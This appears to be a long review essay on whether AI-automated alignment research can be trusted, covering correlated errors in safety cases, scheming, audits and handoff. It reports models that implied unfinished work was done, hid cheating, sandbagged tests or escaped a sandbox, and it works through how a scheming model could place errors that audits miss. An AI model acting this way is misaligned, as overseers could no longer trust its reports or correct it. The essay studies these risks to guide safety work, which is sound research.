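In the paper's example, ten studies each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all ten depend on the same assumption without anyone realising it. That assumption might be the persona selection model, a theory that a language model's behaviour comes largely from a character it learned to play in training.

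Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and that each of ten studies gets a result that is three times as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the reviewer treats the studies as independent, their probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if, after all ten studies, there is still a 10% chance that the theory they rely on is false, and the studies provide no evidence about scheming in that case, the probability is about 5%. The reviewer can be this overconfident even if none of the studies contains a mistake, provided each one is right about what follows from the theory.

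Bowkis and colleagues identify three reasons errors may be correlated. First, copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and different models may have learned from the same data or the same flawed reward signal. Second, human reviewers share biases. Third, studies may use the same methods, concepts and assumptions. In the example from the start of this report, every test fitted inside a single session. A hundred more studies with that limit would make the evidence look much stronger, but they still wouldn't test behavior that spans several sessions.

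Some shared causes are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. A reviewer who compares the papers two at a time can miss others. Suppose three lines of evidence are each wrong 10% of the time, and any given pair is wrong together 1% of the time, as independence predicts. Whenever two are wrong, the third could still always be wrong too. All three would then be wrong together 1% of the time, ten times as often as independence predicts, even though each pair looks independent.

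Errors that had looked unrelated can also suddenly start to coincide. Many studies might leave out gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training, because current models can't do it. If the next agent learns to do it, those studies all fail at once.

A reader of the LessWrong summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, compared this with finance before 2008. Analysts priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model looked right on its own, but the combined position was catastrophically wrong. The reader doubted that a better way of combining the evidence would have caught this, because nobody involved had an incentive to question how the problem was framed. The comparison fits alignment well, because researchers also have to estimate how errors are related using evidence from weaker systems than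 the one they are assessing.

### Whether a better safety case would avoid the problem

An obvious objection to the 64% figure is that a good safety case shouldn't depend on every result. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies safety arguments with several "legs", an approach similar to running several versions of a program in the hope that they won't all fail together. Barrett and colleagues also suggest supporting a claim with arguments that rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. This is a good answer to the first illustration, since a case with several legs can survive isolated flaws. But the remaining risk then comes mostly from whatever the legs have in common, which is the problem in the second illustration.

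A developer might instead rely on a few decisive studies, since the correlations among a small set of results are simpler. Bowkis and colleagues reply that if an agent selects the studies, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. People could choose the studies themselves, but then they would need a decent understanding of everything they left out.

Another reader of the summary thought the paper considered the wrong kind of research. In this reader's view, the hope is that AI will build a whole theory of alignment from the ground up, compressing centuries of human work into years, rather than collect test results about the next model. A good enough theory could replace a great deal of weak evidence, and the paper allows that, at one extreme, a single experiment might settle the matter. But people would still have to understand the theory and check that its assumptions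 are true of real systems.

### Discounting and modelling the evidence

A third reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expected people to be more cautious than the argument implies. People usually trust delegated work less than their own. If they know that some AI research is slop but can't tell which, it will change their minds less, and millions of AI-written papers might count for only as much as thousands of human ones. The main result would then be slow progress, and any disagreement about safety would come mostly from people's prior views.

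Discounting the research might well work, but only if people discount the body of research as a whole. Discounting each paper separately does little when there are many papers. Even if every study makes safety only 1.1 times as likely relative to danger, a hundred studies treated as independent multiply the odds of safety by almost 14,000. But a developer that discounts its AI's safety research heavily gets less reassurance from it, and has to wait longer or deploy with less evidence.

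A more exact approach is to model the correlations. Bowkis and colleagues point to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases, and to Bayesian belief networks, which map how claims depend on one another and attach probabilities to those links. Such a network would handle the second illustration easily once someone had added the shared cause. It can't include a cause that nobody has thought of, although a developer could add an "unknown shared cause" and choose a probability for it. The result would then depend heavily on that choice.

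Existing methods of scalable oversight don't solve this problem. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges a small part of the dispute. This works best when the parts fit together as a logical argument. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, and the paper finds no existing method that recombines them satisfactorily.

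The paper also proposes having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. These would be scored by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read. But the new studies could score perfectly and still repeat an error that all the originals share, so condensing the research would help mainly by making a shared assumption easier for a person to spot.

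### Whether human research is any better

Human researchers also make correlated errors, because they attend the same universities, read the same papers and follow the same fashions. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and say that at any given moment alignment research could be mostly right or mostly wrong without anyone being able to tell which. But they argue that automation makes the errors harder to find, for the reasons already given, and adds a new kind of correlation when agents share weights and training.

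A comment on Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have excellent judgement. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of a field's research, errors would be more correlated and much of that protection would disappear. The errors would also be hard to isolate, because every stage of the work involves small judgements.

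Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed that correlated errors were a concern but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice a repeated mistake and change the agents' instructions to avoid it. Leike also thought that most of the small judgements don't matter much. A developer can rerun a study done by AI agents with different instructions or a different model far more cheaply than it could assemble a second team of people. But reruns expose an error only if at least one of them avoids it, and somebody has to recognise which answer is right.

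## The case that deliberate deception is the larger danger

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first AI researcher isn't scheming. If it is, some of the errors in its work may be deliberate, and checks that would catch unintentional errors may miss them. Several people who accept much of Wentworth's argument about slop still don't consider scheming a smaller danger.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates a chance of about 25% that a model would scheme, meaning that it would do well in training largely to gain power later. The estimate is for a model that is somewhat more able than people, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. Carlsmith argues that good behaviour may be a useful strategy for almost any long-term goal. A model that wanted to satisfy its curiosity forever, whatever the harm,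 would have reason to act helpful until people could no longer correct it, and so would a model that wanted to fill the world with paperclips. The goals that would produce equally good behaviour without scheming are much more specific, so training might well arrive at a goal that leads to scheming.

The figure is a personal judgement, and Carlsmith also sees reasons for comfort. Training might keep changing a model's goals even while it behaves well, in which case the strategy wouldn't work. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could lower the model's performance. And a scheming model causes a catastrophe only if its scheme succeeds. The case for treating scheming as the larger danger therefore depends on how much more damage a schemer could do than an honest but unreliable researcher.

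### Errors chosen to do harm

Carlsmith worries most about "early undermining", in which an AI that is still too weak to escape human control quietly works against alignment and security efforts. For instance, it might produce alignment research that will fail in ways that help a later takeover. As an analogy, Carlsmith contrasts buggy software that impresses a boss who knows nothing about computers with software that embezzles money without the boss noticing. A weak supervisor may miss either fault, but only the second program is designed to cause a particular loss.

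Suppose a safety assessment uses 200 results, and an error would be disastrous in only ten of them. If each result has an independent 5% chance of error, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten is wrong. A schemer needs only one error and can place it among the ten. It can also choose an error that makes the next system look safer, while an accidental error might just as easily make people too cautious.

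That comparison assumes that accidental errors are equally likely on every question, which Wentworth denies. He expects them to cluster on questions that are hard to judge, and to favour the answers people hope for. If each of the ten crucial results had a 30% chance of an error, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 97%, so a schemer could raise it only slightly.

Sabotage also usually requires a schemer to give up some reward, and if people discovered it, they could show it to others as a warning and study the schemer. Carlsmith thinks schemers might avoid any misbehaviour until they were extremely confident of getting away with it. A schemer that cautious might do honest research for a long time.

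A schemer also might not single out safety research for sabotage. In the discussion under *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one participant pointed out that a future superintelligence might be as dangerous to an early schemer as to people. The schemer would then have its own alignment problem and some reason to want good research on it. On the other hand, success is easier to measure in capabilities research, so deliberately poor work is harder to hide there.

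### What an audit would find

Accidental errors tend to be detectable. A model that makes mistakes in 5% of its results will make them in the results people check as well as in the rest. If a developer picks 40 of 200 results at random and examines them closely, about two of the 40 should contain mistakes.

| Errors in the 200 results | Errors that reviewers recognise when they examine them | Chance that the audit finds at least one |
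|---|---|---|
| Accidental, 5% chance in each result | All | 87% |
| One deliberate error | All | 20% |
| Accidental, 5% chance in each result | One in ten | 18% |
| One deliberate error | One in ten | 2% |

In the first row, the chance that all 40 results are sound is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the audit finds an error about 87% of the time. The developer then knows that the work is unreliable and can check the other 160 results. In the second row, the deliberate error is among the 40 only 20% of the time. Otherwise the audit finds nothing, and the developer becomes more confident in research that the model has sabotaged.

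But these two rows assume that reviewers recognise every error they examine. If they recognise only one accidental error in ten, each result they check gives them a 0.5% chance of catching one, and the chance of catching any during the whole audit falls to about 18%. The developer would then approve work containing about ten mistakes more than four times out of five. A single deliberate error would still be harder to find if reviewers were equally bad at recognising it, but the audit would offer little protection against either kind.

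The argument that ordinary errors are easier to catch assumes that reviewers will recognize an error when they see it. That holds for a bug that shows up as soon as somebody reruns the code, but not for a test that measures the wrong thing when the reviewers share the assumption behind it. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that reviewers will recognize errors, because much of the important alignment research on roughly human-level models may consist of simple experiments that people can check. Wentworth expects the important errors to be ones that reviewers miss because they share the mistaken assumption.

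An audit is also more likely to catch a schemer that has to act repeatedly. If it planted one error in each of ten such batches, and reviewers recognised every error they examined, they would catch at least one about 89% of the time. They would also learn much more from one proven act of sabotage than from one mistake, because sabotage would cast doubt on everything else the model had done.

### Asking a model about its own work

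A model with no hidden plan has no lasting reason to conceal its errors, so people can simply ask about them. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes doing this with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models would leave parts of a large task undone while implying that they had finished, but they typically admitted it at once when Greenblatt asked whether they had followed all the instructions. In another case, several runs worked on one problem in parallel, and one got a much better score by blatantly cheating. Greenblatt had a model combine the approaches and describe them. The model's description didn't draw attention to the cheating, but when Greenblatt asked, the model immediately said that there had been cheating.

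A schemer would give whatever answer served its plan. Carlsmith uses "honest tests", which offer a model a real opportunity instead of trying to trick it, to explain how a schemer differs from a model that cares only about its score on the current task. If people truthfully offer the score-seeking model a high score for behaving badly, it will accept, and they will learn what it wants. A schemer may turn the offer down because it hopes for more power later, and people who don't know its goal can't be sure what would tempt it.

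Tests of ability have the same weakness. If people ask a score-seeking model to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, it has every reason to do its best, because anyone can see whether the banana is there. A schemer might fail on purpose to hide what it can do.

Even without scheming, self-criticism reveals only the flaws a model can recognise. The model that tested access restrictions only within single sessions might sincerely report that its test had no gaps. Separate AI reviewers help, but Greenblatt found that they sometimes believed the misleading write-ups they were supposed to check. A mix of prompts and reviews that Greenblatt tailored to the problem fixed about 80% of one part of it and 50% of another. Setting this up required human judgement, and Greenblatt expects any particular check to work less well once an AI is optimising against it.

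Questioning may also catch some schemers. One defender of control research imagined an AI that occasionally lies when answering a numerical question that would take a person eight hours. The developer could ask the question twice in different words and demand the reasoning each time. The AI would need two convincing explanations that led to the same wrong number. Wentworth's doubt about asking twice applies here too, because both a natural, honest mistake and a lie modelled on one would pass this check.

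### Catastrophe without bad research

A schemer could cause a catastrophe without anyone accepting bad research. It could leave security holes in a company's code and use them later to escape, or secretly run copies of itself on the company's computers. A group that wanted to build a biological weapon could also obtain the schemer.

This possibility is central to Shlegeris's reply to Wentworth. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, agrees that the essay reasonably describes control's main limitations, but thinks that preventing early schemers from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a massive scale, would quite reliably make the world safer, and that the burden is on sceptics to show otherwise. The reply doesn't estimate how much safer, partly because that would require a detailed forecast. For example, escaped AIs might push developers into building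 a superintelligence that they couldn't control and wouldn't otherwise have built.

Wentworth counts all this as risk from early systems, and therefore as a small part of the total risk. Another participant in *The Case Against AI Control Research* objected that slop is probably much harder to fix if the AIs producing it are also scheming. Greenblatt makes a similar point about methods that get a model to carry good habits from easy tasks to hard ones. These methods might mostly solve slop if the model isn't scheming, but by default they would achieve very little against a schemer.

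Another reply is that people may have to solve both problems, even if slop matters five or ten times as much as scheming. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* likewise treats the absence of scheming as a requirement for relying on AI for safety work, alongside good performance on the work itself. This is a good reason not to ignore scheming, but it doesn't make scheming the larger danger. Suppose slop would ruin a handoff 50% of the time and scheming would independently ruin it 10% of the time. The handoff would then succeed 45% of the time. Eliminating scheming would raise this to 50%, while eliminating slop would raise it to 90%.

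That ranking reverses only if scheming is more likely. One commenter on Wentworth's essay believes it is, at least for AI that outperforms the best human experts. The commenter thinks that if such systems aren't aligned by default, scheming and serious sabotage are quite probable, and may be the main reason building trustworthy successors could be very hard.

### What recent tests show

Direct evidence on scheming is hard to get, as Carlsmith anticipated. Researchers can deliberately train a model to show parts of the behaviour, but that doesn't reveal how often it would arise by itself. The best evidence would come from catching a model that schemes without being deliberately trained to, but such a model would try to avoid being caught.

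Tests since then have shown more about models' capabilities than about their goals. *When AIs Scheme* (2026), a review on a personal blog, concludes that experiments have confirmed that AI systems can deceive strategically. One of the main papers it discusses is a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of training meant to prevent scheming. The review also warns that people are gradually losing their main way of detecting deception, reading a model's reasoning. In one example, the reasoning is made up of English words that a human reader can't make sense of.

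There is also some evidence about containment. Fred Talks (2026), a collection of reprinted articles, includes Kai Williams's account of an early version of a new Anthropic model. The model emailed Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company, to say that it had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This ability matters because escape is one of the direct routes to catastrophe, but the model didn't keep its escape secret.

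Greenblatt's experience is evidence against scheming in current models. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports a lot of misleading work, but no direct and obviously intentional lies from Anthropic's models, and Greenblatt doesn't think the behaviour reflects coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. A commenter on the essay also believes that current AIs don't scheme.

This is mildly reassuring, but Greenblatt notes that a world in which schemers are waiting for an opportunity would resemble one in which alignment had turned out to be easy. People could tell the difference if they were confident that the models were too weak to scheme without being caught. That may be a reasonable belief about some current models, but it will get harder to defend as models improve.

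Greenblatt now expects slop to be the more likely problem around the time AI fully automates AI research. This partly depends on models continuing to reason in text that people can read. Greenblatt thinks that before then, developers will probably adopt forms of reasoning or memory that people can't read, and would worry much more about scheming if they did. Greenblatt would be very worried about scheming in far more capable systems either way. On this view, Wentworth could be right about the first automated researchers but wrong about systems that arrive soon afterwards.

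### Where apparent-success-seeking fits

Most of the misbehaviour Greenblatt describes is apparent-success-seeking, which is neither an innocent mistake nor a long-term plot. Greenblatt suspects it comes mostly from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, rather than from one clear aim. Alex Mallen discusses a broader set of such motives in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026). A "fitness-seeker" is an AI that wants to do well in training and evaluation, or something closely related, such as to be kept in use by developers.

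Mallen considers most fitness-seekers safer than classic schemers. Developers can often satisfy fitness-seekers easily. Fitness-seekers also tend to be selfish, so a model that seeks reward only for its current task would readily report another copy of itself to get it. And they tend to misbehave early and visibly, because they can't wait years for a reward. In the near term, Mallen expects the main danger to be "Potemkin work", safety research that looks impressive but isn't reliable. It affects people who rely on it the same way slop does.

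The longer-term dangers of fitness-seeking models look more like those of scheming. One copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal during use, perhaps because somebody gave it an ambitious task, and spread that goal to other copies through shared memory. An outsider or another AI might win a model's help with a small bribe. A sufficiently powerful model might take control of whatever determines its reward, as the most reliable way to secure it.

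The last of these is close to the story in Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). Cotra considers a powerful model that developers train with human feedback on many kinds of task. The model learns to pursue measured quality instead of actual quality, and eventually seizes control of its reward and defends that control against people. Cotra says a model plays the "training game" when it works out what earns reward and pursues that. In the appendices, Cotra argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to do this is claiming to know a specific way that training consistently falls short. Carlsmith agrees that reward-seeking is a natural guess, but points out that training on rewards doesn't by itself make reward the model's goal.

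Efforts to eliminate apparent-success-seeking could also produce schemers. Developers prefer training methods whose models behave well in real use. This preference favours models that game their training but behave well elsewhere, as a schemer would. Greenblatt notes that other kinds of model also fit this description, so schemers aren't inevitable. According to Mallen, the fitness-seeker closest to a schemer is one that wants to be the model doing the work throughout its deployment. Such a model might hide its own misconduct, and that of other copies, to keep developers from replacing it.

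For mixed cases, Carlsmith suggests asking whether a model is enough of a schemer to be dangerous in the same way: whether it hides its aims even on honest tests, whether its goals reach far enough into the future for it to benefit from a takeover, and whether it holds back or sabotages work to help one along. The models Greenblatt describes mostly don't fit, since they tend to admit their faults when asked. But the answer could change if developers train models on much longer tasks. If a takeover would take at least six months, a model that cares only about its score next week would not benefit from it, but one that cares about its score next year might.

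The comparison between slop and scheming therefore depends partly on how people classify the cases in between. Suppose a model whose only goal is to look successful writes a misleading safety report, and its successor develops a more ambitious goal and seizes power. People who agree on everything that happened could still disagree about whether to blame flawed research or scheming. Mallen counts a catastrophe like this as a risk from fitness-seeking if developers could have averted it by preventing that motive, even if the AI that took power had a different one.

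## The case that testing and review can keep automated research sound

Flawed research does harm only if people accept it, whatever the model that wrote it was trying to do. People more hopeful about automation think developers can learn to tell good alignment research from bad, first by checking the work itself and later by finding good reasons to trust the AI that produces it. Jan Leike's version of this argument dates back to OpenAI's 2022 plan, which claimed that reviewing alignment research is much easier than doing it.

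### Whether checking is easier than doing

Someone who needs an hour to solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. If alignment research is also much faster to check than to do, a few experts can supervise many AI researchers. But a person checking a sudoku knows the rules. Wentworth replies, in effect, that people who ask an AI to solve alignment don't know the equivalent rules for alignment, so they can't recognise a solution.

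Leike's essay of January 2026, *Alignment is not solved*, relies less on the general claim than on recent progress that Anthropic can measure. In Anthropic's test, one AI agent puts a model into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A second AI then judges the result. Leike considers the resulting score very imperfect but the best measure available. By this measure, the Claude models that Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those from May. Simple fixes, such as adding some targeted training data, nearly eliminated particular kinds of misbehaviour.

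Models sometimes realise that they are being tested, which could make their scores misleading. Anthropic found a dataset that was causing much of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5 and removed it, and the final model was less aware of tests and better behaved. Leike concludes that test awareness has some effect on the scores, but that the effect is small compared with the overall improvement. However, scores can also rise, as reviewers' ratings can, simply because developers have fixed the misbehaviour they can see.

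Leike accepts that today's methods depend on people being able to read and understand what models do. Once they can't, improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". But Leike still thinks, as in 2022, that people only need to align an automated researcher about as capable as they are. Leike expects people to be able to follow its work because it would be in their own field.

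Progress is also easy to measure in some parts of the field, such as research on how well a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 90% right when trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 80% right when trained on the supervisor's answers instead, the training method has recovered two-thirds of the gap. An AI can try thousands of methods and keep those that recover the most.

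Fuzzy tasks are harder. Leike says Anthropic spent much of 2025 on them without much progress, and he doesn't really know why. One possible workaround is for models with poor judgement about which ideas are promising to try many of them, and for people to pick out the interesting results and have models replicate them many times. Leike adds that researchers spend only a small part of their time choosing what to work on, so automating everything else would still make them far more productive.

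That is a good argument about productivity, but a decision that takes little time can still determine whether the work is useful. Replicating a study also repeats any flaws in its design, such as the limit to single sessions in the earlier test of access restrictions.

If alignment arguments were easy to check, one would also expect experts to agree more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has disagreed with Paul Christiano about alignment for years. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that both of them are honest humans, and people still can't work out which of them is right. He asks how the same people would verify the arguments of an AI, which is far more alien and might be lying.

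Redwood Research is less worried by this kind of disagreement. Its post on deferring to AIs names four people in the field who disagree a great deal (Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares) and suggests that an AI with judgement as good as any of theirs would probably be good enough. Mistaken views might make the work several times slower, but experiments could settle many of the disputes. Human researchers would also disagree if they did all the work, so disagreement alone isn't a reason to prefer them to automated research, but this doesn't show that either approach is safe.

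### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) explains in more detail how checking could work. The goal is an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would also qualify, and that it is probably much easier.

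People can decide whether to trust research by examining the research itself or the process that produced it, and they usually do both without noticing. Carlsmith imagines a detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi from Bob and believes it partly because Bob probably couldn't make up such a good story. The same story would be much weaker evidence if Bob were a superintelligence.

Human peer review is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem of how well people can review AI research. Reviewers of a human colleague's paper generally have good reason to think the author was trying to get the right answer. They may reliably catch honest mistakes but miss deliberately hidden ones, which is fine if they have other grounds for trusting the author. They may lack those grounds with an AI, so they have to check the work more strictly or learn more about the AI.

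AI can help check research through debate and other kinds of scalable oversight. Nobody knows how much these methods can help. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could assess new research in string theory, even with AIs debating it for them. But an AI that matches the best human experts should be much easier to supervise than one that far exceeds them.

The other approach is to study how an AI's behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they can't. Suppose physicists can mark problems of difficulty one and two, but not three. They can train an AI on level one and see whether it also does well on level two. If it does, that is some evidence that it will do well on level three. They can also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. A scheming AI could manipulate the results of such tests, so Carlsmith thinks detecting and preventing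 scheming is especially important for this approach. Even without scheming, the step from level two to level three might be different in kind from the step from one to two.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In a few cases people can check an answer without considering its source, even if that source is a hostile superintelligence. Carlsmith gives the example of finding the two prime factors of a large number. If someone says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two and see that it is true.

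AI's results in mathematics in 2026 show how powerful this kind of checking can be. In October OpenAI released 372 of them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving problems with no known efficient method. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has a certificate in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, thought the written proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics, and people had apparently understood almost none of the 372 proofs at the time.

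In Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the formal theorem and its definitions mean what was intended, and that the author hasn't added an extra assumption. They also have to trust the kernel, but it is small, and mathematicians use the same one for every proof.

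This is far less work than reading the proof. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the most important problems in mathematics. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. The statement of the theorem is tiny by comparison.

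The proof assistant Lean is an almost complete defence against slop, because its kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid, however baffling or well written the proof is. Even in mathematics, though, not every result has this protection. Only some of OpenAI's 372 results had Lean certificates when the company released them, and the others still depended on human readers.

Nobody can yet do the same for the claim that a future AI will behave well, partly because somebody would first have to state the claim formally. To prove that a model never gets round its access restrictions, for example, a developer would have to define a breach. If the definition covered only single sessions, like the test in the earlier example, Lean would correctly verify a theorem that didn't rule out breaches spread across several sessions. A person who overlooked a problem when designing the test could easily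 overlook it again when writing the definition.

A proof about behaviour also needs premises about the AI and its surroundings. A developer knows the exact weights of a model it has trained, but has no exact description of the people, computers and other AIs the model will encounter. For an untrained successor, even the weights are unknown. The evidence for premises about these unknowns would come from experiments and human judgement. Formal proof can still help with parts of the problem, for instance by showing that the software enforcing a restriction meets its specification, or that a conclusion follows from a theory of alignment. But much of the difficulty in alignment is in choosing the right statement to prove and the right assumptions, and people using Lean still have to make both choices themselves.

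The 2026 results fit Wentworth's expectation that AI would make real breakthroughs in fields where people can check the work, but they don't show whether he is right about alignment. They also make it less likely that AI systems will produce poor alignment research simply because they lack the ability to do original work. If the research is poor, a more likely reason is that developers haven't found a way to get the systems to apply that ability to questions without a clear test of success.

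### Starting with research that experiments can test

Most science works without machine-checked proofs. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on coding tasks. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people must judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretation with further experiments. Biology, physics and much alignment research work this way. For example, alignment researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and see which auditing methods find it.

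Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because people can only think and argue about it. Philosophy is a typical example. In alignment, it includes working out what could go wrong with systems that don't exist yet, and planning an overall strategy. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it wouldn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Research can move between categories. Deceptive AI was once almost entirely a subject for theory, but researchers can now run experiments on parts of it.

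Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, because people have a good record of judging it, and then using it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, a developer could train an AI on data that excludes some recent results in string theory, and see whether physicists from other fields could use it to reach those results. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could ask an AI with no knowledge of recent events to forecast them. An automated researcher could run huge numbers of these experiments and suggest new ones.

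These experiments would show which methods work when somebody already knows the answer. A method that helps a physicist evaluate string theory might still fail on a question about superintelligence, where the experts could all share the same mistake. The experiments are still worth running, since a method that fails on known answers is unlikely to work on unknown ones, but passing is weaker evidence that a method works than failing is that it doesn't.

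Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without major untestable conceptual advances, though even the safety case for that researcher would be partly conceptual. Somebody would have to combine many different pieces of evidence into one estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues start from a similar plan, in which AI agents take over experimental work first, but they expect errors to build up when the evidence is combined. The two sides largely agree that experiments are useful but disagree about how reliably people can combine the results.

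Another common objection is that nobody can safely run the most important experiment, giving a superintelligence a real chance to take over the world. Carlsmith replies that people often make good predictions about situations they haven't tested. For example, someone who knows Bob well can be confident, before handing him a knife, that he won't stab them. This is a fair point, but the knife doesn't make Bob more intelligent. A new AI may differ from its predecessor in ways that matter more than whether Bob has a knife, so Carlsmith's argument works better for an AI at the level of human experts than for a superintelligence.

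Commercial pressure might help, because companies want AI that can cure diseases and plan business strategies, and they will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems to get it. But Carlsmith cautions that a flawed safety case, unlike a failed training run, may leave no chance to try again. He adds that companies might automate AI research long before they automate biology, so the solutions could come too late.

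### When people can stop checking

An AI could do excellent alignment research while people continued to review it. Josh Clymer, a safety researcher whose work Carlsmith cites, considers when people could safely stop reviewing it. Clymer says the handoff has happened once AI systems do most of the software side of AI research and human oversight no longer has much effect on safety. A developer could pass this point without deciding to. Suppose AI agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. Reviewing each task for just five minutes would require more than 100 full-time reviewers, who would probably miss anything subtle.

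Clymer sets two conditions. The AI systems must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires, and they must be more trustworthy, meaning about as safe as they appear and likely to stay that way until the job is done. Both conditions compare AI with people, who also make mistakes, leak secrets and tell their colleagues what they want to hear. An AI could therefore meet both and still be likely to fail if the human team would have been likely to fail.

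The first condition is easier to test. Researchers could work with the AI for several months, or train a version without the safety research from a particular year and see whether it rediscovers that year's findings. For the second condition, Clymer mainly argues that an AI that behaves well in tests, and isn't faking it, will probably behave well on similar tasks. But the real job might involve the equivalent of many years of research, which no test would fully resemble.

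Clymer proposes that the AI systems extend the tests themselves, moving to slightly harder tasks each time and correcting any problems they find. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push but goes over the edge after a big enough one. If each step is small, the errors may not build up. Clymer doesn't know whether alignment works like this. The argument also requires that the AI systems not share all their weaknesses, because a bad idea that persuaded one copy of a model could persuade all of them.

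Yudkowsky challenged Clymer to explain how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. He gave the example of a charity that believes advanced AI is decades away. It holds essay contests to find flaws in its views, but its judges always give the prize to a reassuring essay. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to be reassuring.

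Clymer replied that the AI should learn how people improve their opinions, not copy their current ones. If it changes its mind in response to evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do, and it isn't hiding bad intentions, then giving it a long time to think should work about as well as giving those people the same time. This improves on rewarding the right conclusions, because people can test this approach on questions that have since been settled. But the charity's judges would still have to choose which changes of mind looked sensible, and they might favour the ones that led back to their own views.

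Another participant in that discussion doubted that developers could fix the problems their tests revealed. If they trained an AI until it no longer showed signs of scheming, they mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the scheming or only the signs. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and checking the result with a different one. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between training on a test and using it only for checking. A separate second test helps, provided the AI can't fool both in the same way.

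### Testing for work that nobody can check

Redwood Research's post mostly sets scheming aside and considers what else an AI would need before people could leave safety to it. The AI should have judgement comparable to top human experts' and actually use it on questions where nobody can check the answer. It should also be only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are more likely to be scheming and probably harder to supervise.

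The AI doesn't have to be perfect if it is good enough to make its successors better aligned and wiser than itself. The post calls this state the "Basin of Good Deference". Given a good start, it estimates a chance of perhaps more than 90% that the AIs would manage the risks successfully, even with only about a month's lead over competitors. It expresses much less confidence about how to reach a good start, or how developers would know they had.

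One suggestion is to test the AI on unpublished research. MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research organisation, both have unpublished work on questions that may resemble the hardest ones in alignment. An AI that had never seen this work could try to reproduce or improve on it. This would measure how far the AI agrees with those researchers, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that its answers are correct.

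Developers could also measure how much the quality of their supervision matters. They might train several versions of a model, deliberately giving some of them worse feedback than they could, and have their best reviewers compare the results. If slightly worse feedback leads to much worse research, their best feedback probably isn't good enough either. If it makes little difference, they have some reason to hope that the model would also do well on work too hard for their best reviewers to judge. Redwood Research would ideally plot research quality against feedback quality and extend the curve to harder and longer tasks, but doesn't expect real measurements to be so tidy.

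Long trials are possible too. If AI systems work 50 times as fast as people, five months of work after the handoff would be equivalent to about 20 years of human research. A one-month trial would cover about four years of it, so the real job would be only five times as long as the trial. But someone has to judge what the AI produced. According to the post, checking a messy conceptual project that would take people several years might take many months or even years. A group that is hopeful about automation thus accepts that checking isn't much easier than doing the work, at least for some of the research that matters most.

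The post concludes that behavioural tests can probably guide improvements but won't provide high assurance. Testing would probably be a mess if developers had only a few months, and much easier if they had a few years. Redwood Research still thinks a hurried handoff may be the best choice for developers who can't slow down. A company that needed to fit 25 years' worth of research into a three-month lead would have to work 100 times as fast as people do, which would be impossible if every important result had to wait for a human reviewer.

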